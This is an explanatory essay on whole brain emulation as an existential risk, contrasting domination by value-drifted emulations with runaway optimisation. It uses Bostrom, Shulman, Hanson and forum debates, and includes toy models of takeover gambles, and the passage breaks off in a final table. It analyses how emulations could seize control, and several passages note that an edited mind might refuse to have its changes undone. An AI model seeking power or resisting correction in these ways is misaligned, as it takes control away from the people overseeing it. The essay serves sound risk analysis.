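# Whole brain emulation as an existential risk: domination by unfamiliar minds compared with runaway optimisation

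## What a brain emulation is, and the two outcomes people fear

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain's owner would. No human emulation exists, but the idea has a sizeable literature in neuroscience and philosophy, because a working one would be a human mind in the form of software, able to do things that people can't. Some writers on the long-term future worry that such minds could cause either of two catastrophes from which there would be no recovery. In one, emulations and their altered descendants come to run the world while their values drift from anything present humans would recognise. In the other, some mind or process uses nearly everything within reach for a single narrow purpose.

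### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out three requirements: scanning a brain in fine detail, interpreting the scan as a software model, and running that enormous model. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes the route that many people expect to come first. Technicians freeze a brain and slice it layer by layer, recording the neurons' positions and connections in a map called a connectome. A map computes nothing by itself, so modellers add equations for how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, and learning rules for how cells and connections change with experience. A computer then runs the model, with a simulated body and surroundings to supply sights and sounds. Slicing destroys the original brain, so on this route the biological person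 is gone by the time the program starts.

Nobody would need to understand a mind to emulate it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete list of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, could be enough, and that researchers might have all of this without understanding how the parts produce intelligence. Copying a brain helps safety in one way, because its wants are copied too, so no programmer has to do the notoriously hard job of writing down human values. But the people running the emulation might understand its wants no better than they understand a colleague's.

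An emulation differs from a good imitation in that it has to give the right outputs for the same internal reasons as the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

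Emulation can also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a program that behaves and learns as humans in general do from one that reproduces a particular individual, including their memories and skills. This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to make emulations safe by scanning kind and sensible people, because the plan works only if the emulation preserves their kindness. The project could fail altogether, since it assumes that brain activity is computable and that details below some level don't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

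The field is still working on small animals. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced the "upload" of a fruit fly and showed a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, little of this kind of model comes from measurement. In a fly-brain model that a Berkeley group published in 2024, the map supplies the wiring and the number of contacts between cells, but every neuron gets the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the thresholds individually. Work on the human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, is much further back. The largest piece mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons in it, out of roughly 16,000. According to State of Brain Emulation Report's *State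 of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), researchers have yet to record the full brain of any organism at the level of single cells, including a worm with about 300 neurons.

Chalmers treats whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original as separate questions. He leans towards thinking it would be conscious, and says he is unsure whether it would be the same person. Neither answer determines whether emulations could take over the world, because that depends on what they do. But if they did take over, how bad that would be depends a great deal on whether they were conscious.

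### Four things a mind can do once it is software

Emulations could be powerful without being any cleverer than the people they came from, most simply because they can be copied. A child takes about 15 years to mature and then needs years of training, whereas a copy of an emulation is complete at once and knows everything the original knew. Bostrom (2004) estimates in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a population of emulations could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, and with enough computers to run the copies, a single scanned lawyer would become more than a million lawyers in three weeks.

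Emulations could also run faster than living brains, because their speed would depend on hardware rather than brain chemistry. For example, an emulation running a thousand times faster than its original would do about eleven months of thinking while a human minister slept for eight hours.

An emulation's state could also be saved and restored. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an employer who stores an emulation's state at its most productive moment, when it is rested and undistracted. For each short job, the employer starts a fresh copy from that state and deletes the copy when the job is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. It would also mean deleting huge numbers of short-lived minds, and whether they would go along with that is a separate question.

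Finally, an engineer could edit the emulation's program to mimic a drug, a brain operation or a genetic change. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. But the engineer can restore a saved original and try again as often as the computing budget allows, keeping the rare change that helps.

Shulman describes training thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, testing them all, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. This is selective breeding, but much faster because it is done in software. The process selects for performance at work, so the emulations could lose some warmth or humour without this showing in their test scores.

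### A catastrophe with survivors

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because of the second condition, even a crowded, busy world can count as a catastrophe.

The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, so Bostrom leaves out a world war or a ten-year tyranny, horrible as either would be. "Potential" means that the loss is measured against what intelligent life could have achieved, however many minds are still alive. Bostrom called a future a "shriek" if some advanced successor to humanity arises but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and he put a takeover by one self-improving emulation in this category. He called it a "whimper" if an advanced civilisation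 arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have all but disappeared, and he put evolution eroding our values in that category. His 2004 paper describes an extreme result of such a process, a wealthy society with structures more intricate than anything today, but nobody in it whose welfare matters.

The definition also has no special attachment to flesh. The Future of Humanity Institute's own explanation, which GreaterWrong's *Existential risk* quotes, is that "humanity" here does not mean the biological species. Bostrom likewise sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon. So a world in which emulations greatly outnumber biological people, or even replace them, is not a catastrophe automatically. (The people facing replacement may well see it differently.)

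This definition is hard to apply because, as Bostrom admits, nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable. No forecast, however accurate, can settle whether a world run by strange minds with strange values would be a ruin or merely foreign to us, as the present would be to a medieval monk.

Bostrom uses "risk" relative to what people know at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but it still counted as a risk before people knew that. By the same standard, brain emulation is a risk now, even though the technology doesn't exist, if the bad outcomes have some real probability on present knowledge.

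### Drift and runaway

Domination by unfamiliar minds is the outcome in which power passes to emulations or their descendants whose values and ways of thinking have become foreign to present humans. Value drift drives this outcome. Alignment Forum's *Value drift* uses the term for any change over time in the goals of a person or an AI system, often an unintended one. For discussing catastrophe, it is more useful to limit the term to gradual changes in the goals of a mind, or a population of minds, that the earlier minds would not endorse. Someone who grows wiser in a way her younger self would have welcomed has not drifted in this sense. Copies of one person might drift just by living different lives.

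Runaway optimisation is the outcome in which nearly all reachable resources go to one narrow end. One possible cause is a single-minded optimiser, an agent that always prefers more of one quantity. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

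The other way does not require such an agent at the start. If many groups race to settle space, those that put everything into launching the next wave of probes will spread faster than those that stop to enjoy what they have. After enough waves, the fastest groups hold nearly everything and use it to keep spreading. The economist Robin Hanson called this "burning the cosmic commons", and Shulman lists it as one possible outcome of competition among emulations.

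Both outcomes look different depending on whether there is a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A world government could be one. In *What Is a Singleton?*, Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers cannot.

| | Domination by unfamiliar minds | Runaway optimisation |
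|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Usually many emulations or lineages (all the copies of one scanned person) | One agent, or many competitors pushed towards the same end |
| Values | Moving | Fixed by one agent's goal, or held in place by competition |
| What resources are spent on | A variety of ends, many of them foreign to present humans | One narrow end |
| Could it be reversed? | Perhaps, while some minds still want to and have the power | Hardly: the agent would resist, and no competitor could stop alone |

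The bottom row is the least certain. Bostrom warned in 2002 that the evolutionary process could be difficult or impossible to halt once under way, and he meant the erosion of values as well as the race for space. In a population whose members still disagree with each other, at least someone might want to reverse the process.

### Where the two meet

The columns of the table also overlap. In a population of emulations in fierce competition, a small gain in productivity would let a group expand enormously, and a group that fell behind would be unable to afford computer time. Shulman argues that such a population would come under pressure to adopt edits that raise output, even edits that bring some risk of insanity or changed values. Each edit could be small, but the values that survive are the ones that competition rewards. If competition rewards only one thing, a population that began with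 ordinary human wants will end up in runaway optimisation.

Emulations could also lead to runaway optimisation more quickly, by staying human themselves and writing a program. A million fast copies of a good engineer could build an optimiser that has a single goal and is nothing like them. A living engineer might also build one, but it would take longer.

Bostrom's scenario in which a single emulation takes over doesn't fit neatly into either category. It resembles runaway optimisation because one ruler holds power and can keep its values fixed, but those values come from a person, and people usually want more than one thing.

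The main reason to distinguish the two outcomes is that a precaution against one can make the other more likely. Shulman thinks emulations would make it easier to form a singleton, which would raise the danger of a singleton with objectionable values and lower the danger of unrestrained competition. Someone who fears only competition might welcome a strong central power run by copies of one trusted person, while someone who fears only a tyrant might fight to prevent it. Which policy is better depends on how likely each outcome is and how much would be lost.

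### Evidence about minds that do not exist

Since there is no human emulation to observe, all the evidence is indirect, and different kinds bear on different parts of the problem. Laboratory simulations and engineering estimates help predict whether emulation will work, how faithfully and how soon, but simulating a fly's brain doesn't show how an emulated person would use power. Studies of living people show how far human values shift after a brain injury, over a long life or in high office, but none of those people was copied or run at a thousand times normal speed. Economic and evolutionary models show what would follow if copying were cheap and unrestrained, and their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Scenario analysis can trace a takeover step by step and identify the step most likely to fail, but it is much worse at estimating the probability of the whole sequence.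 The path of research also matters, because partial emulations, which capture some of the brain's abilities without reproducing a whole person, might lead to powerful AI before anyone copies a human being. Judging how bad each outcome would be requires moral argument, which experiments can't replace.

The fear of runaway optimisation is easiest to state for an agent with a single goal, which a mind copied from a human brain may not have.

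## Philosophical argument: would a copied human mind pursue one goal without limit?

People want many things at once, and these wants compete. A woman building up a business still gets hungry, misses her friends and eventually wants to go home. Most of her wants also weaken as they are satisfied, so a second house pleases her less than the first, and she would not want a tenth. An emulation of her brain would start out with the same mixture of wants, without a programmer having to specify them. This is the main philosophical reason for thinking that a copied human would not devote the solar system to a single task, as Bostrom's calculating machine does.

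The argument depends on two debatable assumptions: that human wants have limits, and that a copied mind would keep those limits.

### A gamble for everything

Suppose the world contains 1,000 units of resources. Agent A has wants that it can satisfy, and it values r units at 1 − e^(−r), which rises steeply and then flattens just below 1. Agent B is a single-minded optimiser that values r units at r, so the thousandth unit is worth as much to it as the first. Each agent holds 5 units. Someone offers both a gamble in which the winner gets all 1,000 units and the loser gets nothing.

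A's 5 units give it a value of 1 − e^(−5), or 0.9933 out of a possible 1. Winning would add only 0.0067, while losing would take away 0.9933. If q is the chance of losing, A accepts the bet only if 1 − q is above 0.9933, which means q must be below about 0.7%. B compares its 5 units with an average return of 1,000 × (1 − q), so it accepts whenever q is below 99.5%. An attempt to take over the world is roughly this kind of bet, because an emulation that failed could lose everything it has.

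A is only this cautious because it already has enough:

| Units already held | A accepts if the chance of losing is below | B accepts if the chance of losing is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99% |

With 1 unit, A would take a bet it expects to lose more than a third of the time. So an emulation whose owner overworks it and threatens it with deletion could be much more dangerous than a comfortable copy of the same person.

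Agents like A can also share easily. If a hundred of them divide the world equally, each gets 10 units and is 99.995% as satisfied as it could ever be. A hundred agents like B would each get 1% of what they wanted, and could get more only by taking from the others.

However, a limit on wants doesn't rule out a takeover that is almost sure to succeed. If the chance of failure were one in ten thousand, A would accept as well. It would have little use for most of what it won and might leave it alone or give it away, but everyone else would depend on its goodwill.

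### The case for copying people first

In 2010 a contributor to an internet forum about AI risk argued that researchers should pursue emulation ahead of AI designed from scratch. To make a designed AI safe, its builders would have to work out human morality in enough detail to program it, and somebody less careful might finish first. The contributor saw emulation as a short cut because plenty of reasonably sane minds already exist, and researchers would only need to speed them up. The contributor also expected emulations to improve themselves more slowly than a designed AI would, leaving more time to stop a bad outcome.

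The contributor compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe is friendly, give it the best psychiatric examination they can devise, and connect it to the internet. In the other, they emulate 1,000 engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few turn out to be sociopaths, the others can stop them. Ordinary people also understand the danger of a powerful sociopath much better than the danger of a badly specified goal. The only drawback the contributor saw in emulation was that a sociopath in control might enjoy torturing people, whereas a machine whose goal had nothing to do with people would have no reason to.

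Another participant added that any working emulation will probably have motives close to the original person's, whereas the builders of a designed AI will be tempted to give up some safety for speed. The brain's tangled structure might also make rapid self-improvement harder.

The thousand emulations protect each other only if somebody controls copying. Suppose that 2% of them, or 20, are sociopaths. If those 20 could double their number every day and the other 980 made no copies, there would be 1,280 sociopaths after six days.

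Other participants raised the more familiar objections that power corrupts people and that even a kind person can be cruel on a bad day. Some thought the discussion was pointless because designed AI would arrive first. Slow progress since then on emulating even small animals has strengthened that doubt.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), makes a bolder claim about alignment, AI researchers' word for a match between an AI's goals and those of the people it is meant to serve. In the post's example, someone scans her own brain and runs the copy faster. The copy is more capable than she is but wants nearly everything she wants, so a stronger mind can in principle be aligned with a weaker one. The author suspects that this is essentially the only way to align them.

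The post breaks this idea into four claims:

- A typical emulation would care at least a little about its original.
- Near-perfect alignment between the two is possible.
- In practice it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a person unless the agent is built around an emulation of her.
- Perfect alignment without an emulation is impossible.

The author is confident of the first claim, thinks the second is roughly true of some people, and calls the third very strong but "reasonably plausible". If the third is right, a program that learned to serve someone really well would have to model her in such detail that it would contain an emulation of her, even if nobody had scanned her brain.

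The practical plan is to train a network to predict a person's actions using recordings from her brain. Recent recordings make prediction easy at first, but the trainers then supply older and older ones, so the network has to do more of her thinking itself. However, a good predictor need not be a copy, an objection the author takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An actress who can predict exactly what you will say may be cleverer than you and want something different. The argument from inherited motives doesn't cover such an imitation.

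Several readers doubted that even a true copy would stay aligned. One was sure that his own values had changed in ten years and expected a faster copy to diverge sooner. The author answered that people usually endorse such changes. The reader objected that the person endorsing them already has the new values. He guessed that his earlier self, if asked beforehand, would have approved of only about 10% of the changes he now endorses.

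*Alignment as uploading with more steps* concedes much of this. Its author expects an emulation to drift away from the person it was copied from unless someone takes countermeasures, perhaps until it cares only a little about that person. Even that much concern might stop it from taking its original apart for raw materials, at least if it has a comfortable life of its own. But it would not stop emulations from becoming strangers to their originals, so the proposal protects more against runaway optimisation than against domination by unfamiliar minds.

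### Causes with no upper limit

Some causes that people live for have no limit, unlike comfort. A believer may want every mind that could ever exist to share the faith. Someone who thinks the best world is the one with the greatest total welfare has a reason to add another happy life however many already exist. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Bostrom's image of a supercluster of galaxies converted into computers that simulate happy human minds. A person who wanted only this would value resources as B does.

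For most people, a cause competes with family, work and sleep, but this limits their pursuit of it less than one might hope. An agent C, for example, might give 99% of the weight to wants like A's and 1% to a cause like B's. If C uses x units for itself and y for the cause, its value is 0.99 × (1 − e^(−x)) + 0.01 × (y ÷ 1,000).

With 5 units, C accepts the gamble only if the chance of losing is below about 1.7%, so it is nearly as cautious as A. But if C owned all 1,000 units, it would spend about 11.5 on itself and the other 988.5 on the cause. The cause has only 1% of the weight in C's motives, but it would get nearly 99% of the resources because more comfort adds almost nothing past 11.5 units, while the cause can absorb as much as C gives it.

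Ordinary human wants can therefore make an emulation reluctant to risk trying to take control of the world, without doing much to limit how it would use that control if it succeeded. The result would be runaway optimisation if the emulation served a narrow cause, for example if C wanted endless copies of one ideal happy moment.

Real people may be less consistent than C, which would reduce the risk. Many of them doubt their own causes, or feel that others deserve a share regardless of the arithmetic. One reader of *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* suggested giving different fractions of the universe to different ideas of what is good. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* reports that most of the writer's own preferences level off with scale, and that wasting 10 or 20% of what humanity could achieve would not trouble the writer much. This is weak evidence, because both people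 were writing on forums and had no prospect of controlling resources on that scale.

### Human wants are not the same as kindness

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, makes a different objection to the argument from inherited motives. An exact copy of a person would have human desires, as Stalin did, but they would be for its own food, safety and status. Caring about another person's wants nearly as much as one's own is unusual enough to have a special name, love. Dearnaley thinks a properly aligned agent would have no self-interest and would want to survive only to go on helping, which makes it more like an angel than like any human being. He grants that most people have a conscience and so are less dangerous than a machine that cares only about paperclips, but he still wouldn't trust any of them with superhuman powers.

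Dearnaley doesn't believe that virtual luxuries would be enough for an emulated dictator, even though software could provide a palace, banquets and a thousand servants for the price of some computing time. Dictators also want to be safe, to be admired and to make other people live as the dictator thinks they should, and they can get these things only by controlling others. They rarely retire, partly because they have made too many enemies to be safe without power.

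This is a problem for agent A, whose curve flattens because 5 units satisfy it no matter what anyone else has. If A feels safe only when it is stronger than all its rivals, 5 units out of 1,000 are far too few, and it has a reason to keep accumulating for as long as its rivals do. Two frightened agents like this could use up much of the world in an arms race that neither enjoys.

But the objection gives more reason to fear a tyrant than to fear runaway optimisation. A human tyrant would probably spend resources on monuments, relatives, armies and entertainments. The tyrant's subjects would find the tyrant's values hateful but recognisable, at least at first. The tyranny could still be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever.

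Dearnaley proposes that all copies of one person should share a single vote, so that nobody gains political weight by copying themselves. He also thinks that only a well-aligned AI, smarter than any emulation, could police a society in which some emulations were far cleverer than others. This reverses the usual hope that emulations will make AI safe. He considers emulation without such an AI more dangerous than AI without emulation. This is a personal judgement, and its weak point is the assumption that emulations will improve themselves a great deal, which might be difficult.

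In reply to a similar worry, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* recommends emulating more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everybody, so that decent emulations can band together against bad ones. As with the thousand emulations of 2010, this works only while the bad ones can't outnumber or outrun the rest. A reader of Dearnaley's essay made the harsher suggestion that experimenters, who could read and change every part of an emulation's brain, might find out how to make it kinder. The reader would accept this if humanity were desperate, but admitted that it amounted to enslaving and experimenting on a nearly human mind.

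### A mind that can edit its own pleasures

Emulations might also edit themselves. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala describes how someone who would never choose permanent bliss could still end up in it. On a bad day, she adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Now that she is slightly happier, she finds constant bliss less repellent, so she makes another adjustment. Eventually she is perfectly satisfied and does only what she needs to do to survive.

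She chose every step without ever choosing the end result, because each edit produced the person who decided on the next. The woman who made the first adjustment had no say in the later ones. Sotala also retells Bostrom's scenario in which people hand over arithmetic, then language, then their personal decisions to outside programs, and cut away the parts of the brain they no longer use. The process might leave efficient programs but no conscious beings.

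Whether this kind of narrowing threatens anyone else depends on how many resources the pleasure requires. If bliss has a maximum, a mind that has reached it needs a little hardware and some protection, and has no reason to take more. If more computing power means more bliss, or a longer supply of it, then the woman has turned herself into something like B, possibly through choices that each seemed harmless.

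People do resist temptations of this kind, and many refuse drugs they expect to enjoy. An emulation could go further and ask a friend to hold the password to its reward system. But it would need the foresight to do this before its first edit, which is the one that looks least dangerous. If it lived among emulations that had already edited themselves, it would also see how happy they were every day and have to keep refusing.

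### Building the optimiser by accident

Emulations that avoid all of this and remain moderate, decent people could still write a program with a single goal, perhaps by mistake.

Like the gamble, switching on a powerful new AI is a bet with everything at stake. A would refuse if it thought the chance of disaster was above 0.7%. But A acts on its own estimate, so if it puts the chance at 0.1% when the true figure is 10%, it will go ahead, believing the risk is acceptable.

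*Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls this possibility an unintended failure on the emulation's part. Its author also explains why emulations would be tempted: human brains are probably an inefficient way to produce intelligence, so a group that relied only on emulations would fall behind one that trained large AI systems by whatever method worked. The author would let emulations write their own software tools as long as they understood why each tool worked, but thinks these tools would probably not close the gap. Running emulations faster could make safety research a hundred times faster, but this improves safety only if people can also pause the more dangerous work, which could otherwise be sped up just as much.

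### Stay human, or change without a guide

A participant in the 2010 debates combined several of these worries into a dilemma. An emulation might stay close to human ability, which would leave the problem of making superhuman minds safe unsolved. Or it might improve itself before anybody knows how to keep values constant. Its values would then shift as its abilities grew, and enough improvement would produce a powerful mind whose goals nobody had chosen.

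The second half of the dilemma depends on how brains store values. A designed program might keep its goal in one place, so an engineer could edit the rest without changing it. Nobody knows where or how a brain stores what a person cares about, so an edit meant to improve memory might also change loyalties.

Errors of this kind don't tend to cancel out. The participant compared values to a marble on a flat table, which stays where a push leaves it instead of rolling back as it would in a bowl. Once an edit has changed what a mind wants, that mind judges by its new wants and sees nothing to correct. The next edit then pushes it in some other direction. If every edit kept 99% of what mattered to the previous version, and the losses accumulated, only about 37% of the original would remain after a hundred edits.

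An opponent in the same debate argued that this was not so bad. Human values have changed over the centuries, and he thought few people wanted the old ones back. What people say they want today may also differ from what they would want if they knew more, so a change might bring them closer to their deeper values. A large and varied population could restrain members who began to behave badly.

These two people disagreed partly about whether people have fixed values to drift away from. If each person has a definite set of values that they would arrive at on full reflection, then any movement away from it is a loss by their own standard. If people also value being open to change, then some movement is what they wanted. Even on the second view, it matters that the change comes from experience and argument, because a change that is only a side effect of a memory upgrade has no claim to be moral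 progress.

The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because emulations no cleverer than people could still be very fast. A team running at a thousand times normal speed would do a thousand years of research on value preservation in one calendar year. Another participant imagined a singleton of emulations that controlled the pace of AI development everywhere and spent billions of subjective years on making AI safe. Even supporters of this idea agreed that somebody would first have to keep the technology out of other hands. A mind that has been working for a thousand years might also have changed a lot, even if nobody had edited it.

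### Slow, tested and reversible edits

Cautious engineers might try to avoid the dilemma by making one small change at a time, testing each edited copy for months of subjective time, and restoring the saved version if anything seemed wrong. After enough rounds, they might learn which edits raise ability without changing values, even if they had no theory of why.

The saved version could also serve as a judge of later versions. *AGI and Lock-in*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that emulation would let people preserve whole minds and ask them about future choices, while digital error correction would keep the stored information intact. If the engineers ask the original about each new version, they should notice accumulated change that they can miss when they compare each version only with the one just before it, because each shift may be small enough to pass.

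The original is a limited judge because it may not understand the reasoning of a much cleverer mind, and a clever enough mind could talk it into agreeing. A strict original would also reject moral growth it had not yet gone through, much as a ten-year-old might forbid her adult self to give up her toys.

Tests also miss some damaging edits. Suppose that one edit in ten damages the emulation's values and that the tests catch 95% of the damaging ones. Over 200 edits, an average of one damaging edit will get through, with a 63% chance that at least one does. The project can still undo a damaging edit later if somebody notices it and the emulation is not yet strong enough to refuse. An emulation that has come to like its new values would have a motive to refuse.

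Small, reversible edits improve the odds that modest enhancements will go well, because most mistakes could be undone. They help much less once the mind is more capable than its examiners. Testing each edit also takes time, so a rival who skipped the tests would reach the same enhancements sooner.

The safety of such a project depends on quantities that reasoning alone cannot supply. No one knows what fraction of edits would alter values, or how much a person would change over a thousand years of work. It is also unclear whether the human desire for more would keep weakening as resources grew far beyond anything a person has owned. Even if nearly all emulations were as easily satisfied as A, a few that always wanted more might make most of the copies.

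## Economic and evolutionary models: what competition among copies does to values

Emulations with modest wants could live happily and still become a tiny minority if others spent more of their income on copying themselves. Economists can study this process without knowing how an emulated brain works, but they need to know what a copy costs, what it earns and who decides to make one. Hanson worked through these questions in the 1990s, and Bostrom and Shulman both build on his answers.

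### How wages fall to the price of hardware

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, begins with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start with nothing while the original kept her job, her spouse and her paintings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether it could earn enough as a lawyer to reach some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

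Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 living lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run, including loan repayments. The first copy has $90,000 a year to spare, so lenders will finance another. Each new lawyer lowers the wage slightly, and we can assume it halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. The wage is $50,000 at 4,000 lawyers and $25,000 at 16,000, so copying still pays. It stops paying at 100,000 lawyers, when the wage falls to the $10,000 cost of running an emulation.

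By then, most of the original 1,000 lawyers will have left the trade, because a living person can't support a family on $10,000 a year. Clients will spend $1 billion a year on lawyers instead of $100 million, although each lawyer will earn a tenth as much as before.

Wages can fall this far even if most emulations refuse to work for so little. One lawyer might insist on $60,000 before she agrees to be copied, but if another will accept $10,000, his copies can fill every vacancy and would then make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. In trades where no emulation is trained, Hanson expects the same thing to happen more slowly, as investors lend money to copies who plan to learn the work.

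Shulman points out that people making copies would also bid up the price of computing while wages fell, until the two met. Later, as computers became cheaper to make, wages would fall with computer prices. Hanson describes a similar pattern for intelligent machines in general in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. At first, machines do only the few jobs that suit them best, and human wages rise because people with better machines produce more. Once machines can do most jobs, wages may fall as fast as computer prices.

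*The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about a whole society of emulations, keeps the conclusion that wages would be close to subsistence, which for an emulation is mainly the cost of staying switched on. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would equal the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the work. The training share could be tiny. If training one lawyer costs $1 million and 100,000 copies use that training, the share is $10 a copy.

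Values depend heavily on how close wages come to subsistence. An emulation that earns 1% more than its running costs can do almost nothing except work. If it earns 50% more, it can spend a third of its income on music, friends or idleness.

Hanson tries to make low wages less frightening by pointing out that almost every animal has lived near subsistence, as did almost every human until a few hundred years ago (quoted in Econlib, 2016). Poor emulations might also escape hunger and cold, because simulated food and warmth cost very little. But he expects them to work most of the time, and most to be copies that exist only for a short task.

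### Living on investments

Biological people couldn't live on these wages, but Hanson thinks those who own property could do very well. Copies would add to total wealth while pushing wages down, so land, buildings and shares in companies that lend to emulations should become more valuable. Shulman suggests that an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks or less. If it doubled once a month and a person's investments kept pace, $10,000 would become about $41 million in a year. In 1994 Hanson advised anyone who might live to see this to spread their savings across many kinds of asset, or to save more.

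*The behavioral economics of strong AI*, which accepts Hanson's basic economics, concludes that anyone without capital would live at subsistence. Even this may be too hopeful, because a wage that pays for an emulation's hardware might not buy a person enough to eat. People without capital would need help from relatives, charities or the state. Hanson would rather tax emulations and their copies than ban them, and would give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He admits that if every copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

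In Hanson's scenario, biological people get richer while owning a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He advises those who don't want to be copied to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Emulations could therefore come to dominate the world through ordinary loans and sales, without fighting anyone.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, thinks this is still too optimistic. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, he argues that extremely clever emulations would find a way to take the humans' investment income, and that biological people would then go extinct unless the emulations were generous enough to support them.

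Hanson had answered a similar worry in 1994, when he considered emulations that refuse to repay their loans and seize property by force. He compared them to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because they have tall friends and because the killing might spread to blond people and then to other groups. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson wants emulations to live among people, use the same banks and not be taxed especially heavily. Limiting taxes makes it harder to support people without capital, since a tax large enough to feed them might also make emulations resentful.

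The comparison with short people isn't very reassuring. Short people don't hand over much of their pay to tall people who do no work, but emulations with human creditors would do something like this every month. It would also be easy to tell who was biological, and people who think at very different speeds would find it hard to be friends. Still, emulations would have one good reason to respect human property. They would own things under the same laws and would need protection from each other. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, lists possible conflicts between rival cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor lineages. With so many possible enemies, an emulation might not want to set a precedent for theft.

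But humans could lose their income without a revolt. Bostrom observes that a powerful group can rob a weaker one by getting governments to pass unfair laws. If taxes and fees cost human owners 1% of their remaining share of the world's wealth every two weeks, they would have about 7% of their original share left after ten years.

A small share of an enormous economy could still be a fortune, so Baum's prediction of extinction also depends on what the fortune can buy. People need food, and emulations would compete with farmers for land and energy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which applies the wage argument to artificial workers, predicts that such resources will be the main constraint in the long run, although technical progress might keep human wages up for a while. People could starve even as their investments grew if food prices rose faster. Baum doesn't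 say how emulations would take the income, but Hanson's scenario requires property law to protect a rich, idle minority for as long as that minority wants to survive.

### Which lineages grow

The wage argument also implies that values would change. Hanson thinks that few people who would make productive emulations would accept subsistence wages, so if values stayed the same, copying would stop well before wages fell that far. But the few who would accept them are the ones who would be copied, so the average emulation would be much more willing to live a hard life than the average person today, even if nobody had changed their mind. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusually extreme and flexible values, because such people would be the most likely to repay.

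The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 review on Econlib, says that Hanson doesn't take this far enough. Hanson predicts much of emulation society from how people usually behave, but employers would choose who to copy. Caplan expects them to choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. If he is right, the population could seem foreign to us from the first year, even though such people already exist.

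Hanson expects the most successful lineages over many rounds of copying to be those with the highest long-term return on their investments. Emulations that copied themselves simply because they enjoyed having copies would multiply quickly at first and then run short of money. Leisure would survive to the extent that it improved later work, and other luxuries would gradually disappear.

Attitudes to death would probably change too. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of making a fortune but will probably go broke and lose its hardware. An emulation that thinks of this as dying might refuse to create the copy. Another might compare it to forgetting a party because you were drunk, and Hanson expects selection to favour emulations that think this way. He also expects the desire for children to be a disadvantage, since a trained adult copy is a much better investment than a child. But he thinks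 this desire may be the hardest human value to change.

Selection would also work against contentment. Agent A, in the example about gambling for the world's resources, was nearly satisfied with 5 units and had little reason to get more. A lineage like A would stop growing while others carried on. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolution should favour long-term values that rise in a straight line with wealth, almost until the lineage owns the whole world. This is how agent B, the single-minded optimiser, values resources. The selected lineage would always want more, but it would be more careful than B about bets that risk all its wealth at once, because lineages that keep making such bets eventually lose everything. Competition therefore tends to remove the limits on human wants that made a copied person seem safe.

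A small difference in growth is enough for this to happen. Suppose one lineage puts all its effort into growing and doubles once per period. A second lineage spends one hour in twenty on music and friends, and doubles 0.95 times per period. After t periods, the ratio of the first lineage to the second has grown by a factor of 2^(0.05t).

If the faster lineage starts with 1% of the population, its ratio to the rest is 1 to 99. To reach 99%, that ratio has to become 99 to 1, an increase of 99 × 99, or 9,801 times. This takes about 13.26 doublings, or about 265 periods at 0.05 doublings per period. If a period is two weeks, that is about ten years.

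| Periods | Years, at two weeks per period | Faster lineage's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
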